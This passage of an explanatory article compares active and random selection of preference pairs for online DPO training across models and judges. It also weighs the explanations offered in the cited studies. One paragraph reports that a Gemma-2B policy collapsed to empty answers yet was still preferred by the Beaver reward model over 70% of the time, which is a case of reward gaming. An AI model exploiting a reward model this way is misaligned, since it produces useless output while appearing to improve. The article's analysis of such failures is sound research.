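| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver-7B | 54.9% | 75.9% |

Random choice had a higher average than the active rule in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 model as judge. The active rule took about 181 seconds per round of selection and training, compared with 9 for random choice. The extra time could be worthwhile if the rule saved enough expensive expert labels, but here it generally didn't.

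Some policies collapsed but still had high win rates. One Gemma-2B policy gave only empty answers, yet the Beaver reward model preferred it to the starting policy more than 70% of the time. On the harmlessness task, random choice with Gemma-2B and Beaver lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, while the active rule left it unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise fragile training, but the pattern reversed on general instructions with the weak judge DeBERTa, where Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with the active rule and gained 1.1 with random choice. Each setup was run only three times, so a single collapse can produce either result.

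### Rich pools and strong models

Oh and colleagues explain their result in two ways. A policy's own answers may be so informative that a random pair is good enough, and a strongly pretrained model may need only light steering. The second explanation does not fit the results from the pool of 30 models, where selection more than doubled the gain for Tulu 3 8B, which is also built on a strongly pretrained model. But the answers in that pool differed in quality much more than one policy's answers are likely to. Selection may therefore add little in online DPO because the answers are too alike, rather than because they are especially informative.

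Asghari and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because their rule also chose among the current policy's answers. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of human raters. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched offline training with 200,000. Selection can't take credit for that whole saving, because the offline method labelled only the starting policy's answers. The fairer comparison is with their online method, which sends the rater two random answers out of 16, and they report that selecting uncertain pairs brought a large further gain. (They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that extrapolates well beyond their data.)

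A policy's own answers can still be worth selecting among, and the choice of selection rule may matter more. Entropy reflects how varied the policy's answers are, not uncertainty about which answer is better. A request for a poem can have high entropy even when the reward model can easily rank the poems.

The other half of Oh and colleagues' rule picks the pairs that the policy already ranks most confidently. In DPO, the strength of the update from a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward. This factor is 0.5 when the lead is zero and 0.018 when it is 4, so the policy learns very little from a confidently ranked pair if the judge agrees with its ranking. If the judge disagrees, the pair reveals a confident mistake, such as a convincing solution with a wrong answer, but the rule can't target such cases without an answer key.

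In the 30-model experiment, a separate ensemble chose the pairs, and DPO then started with every implicit reward at zero, so a large gap in quality did not mean a weak update. This may be why looking for large gaps worked better there. Neither group tested this explanation.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one selection strategy and no model above 7 billion parameters, and that much larger models might behave differently. Their results are good evidence against that strategy in small models, but weaker evidence against active selection in general. An experiment could separate the effect of the selection rule from that of the pool of answers by testing entropy, ensemble variance and DeltaUCB with the same labelling budget and the same judge, first on one policy's answers and then on answers from many models.
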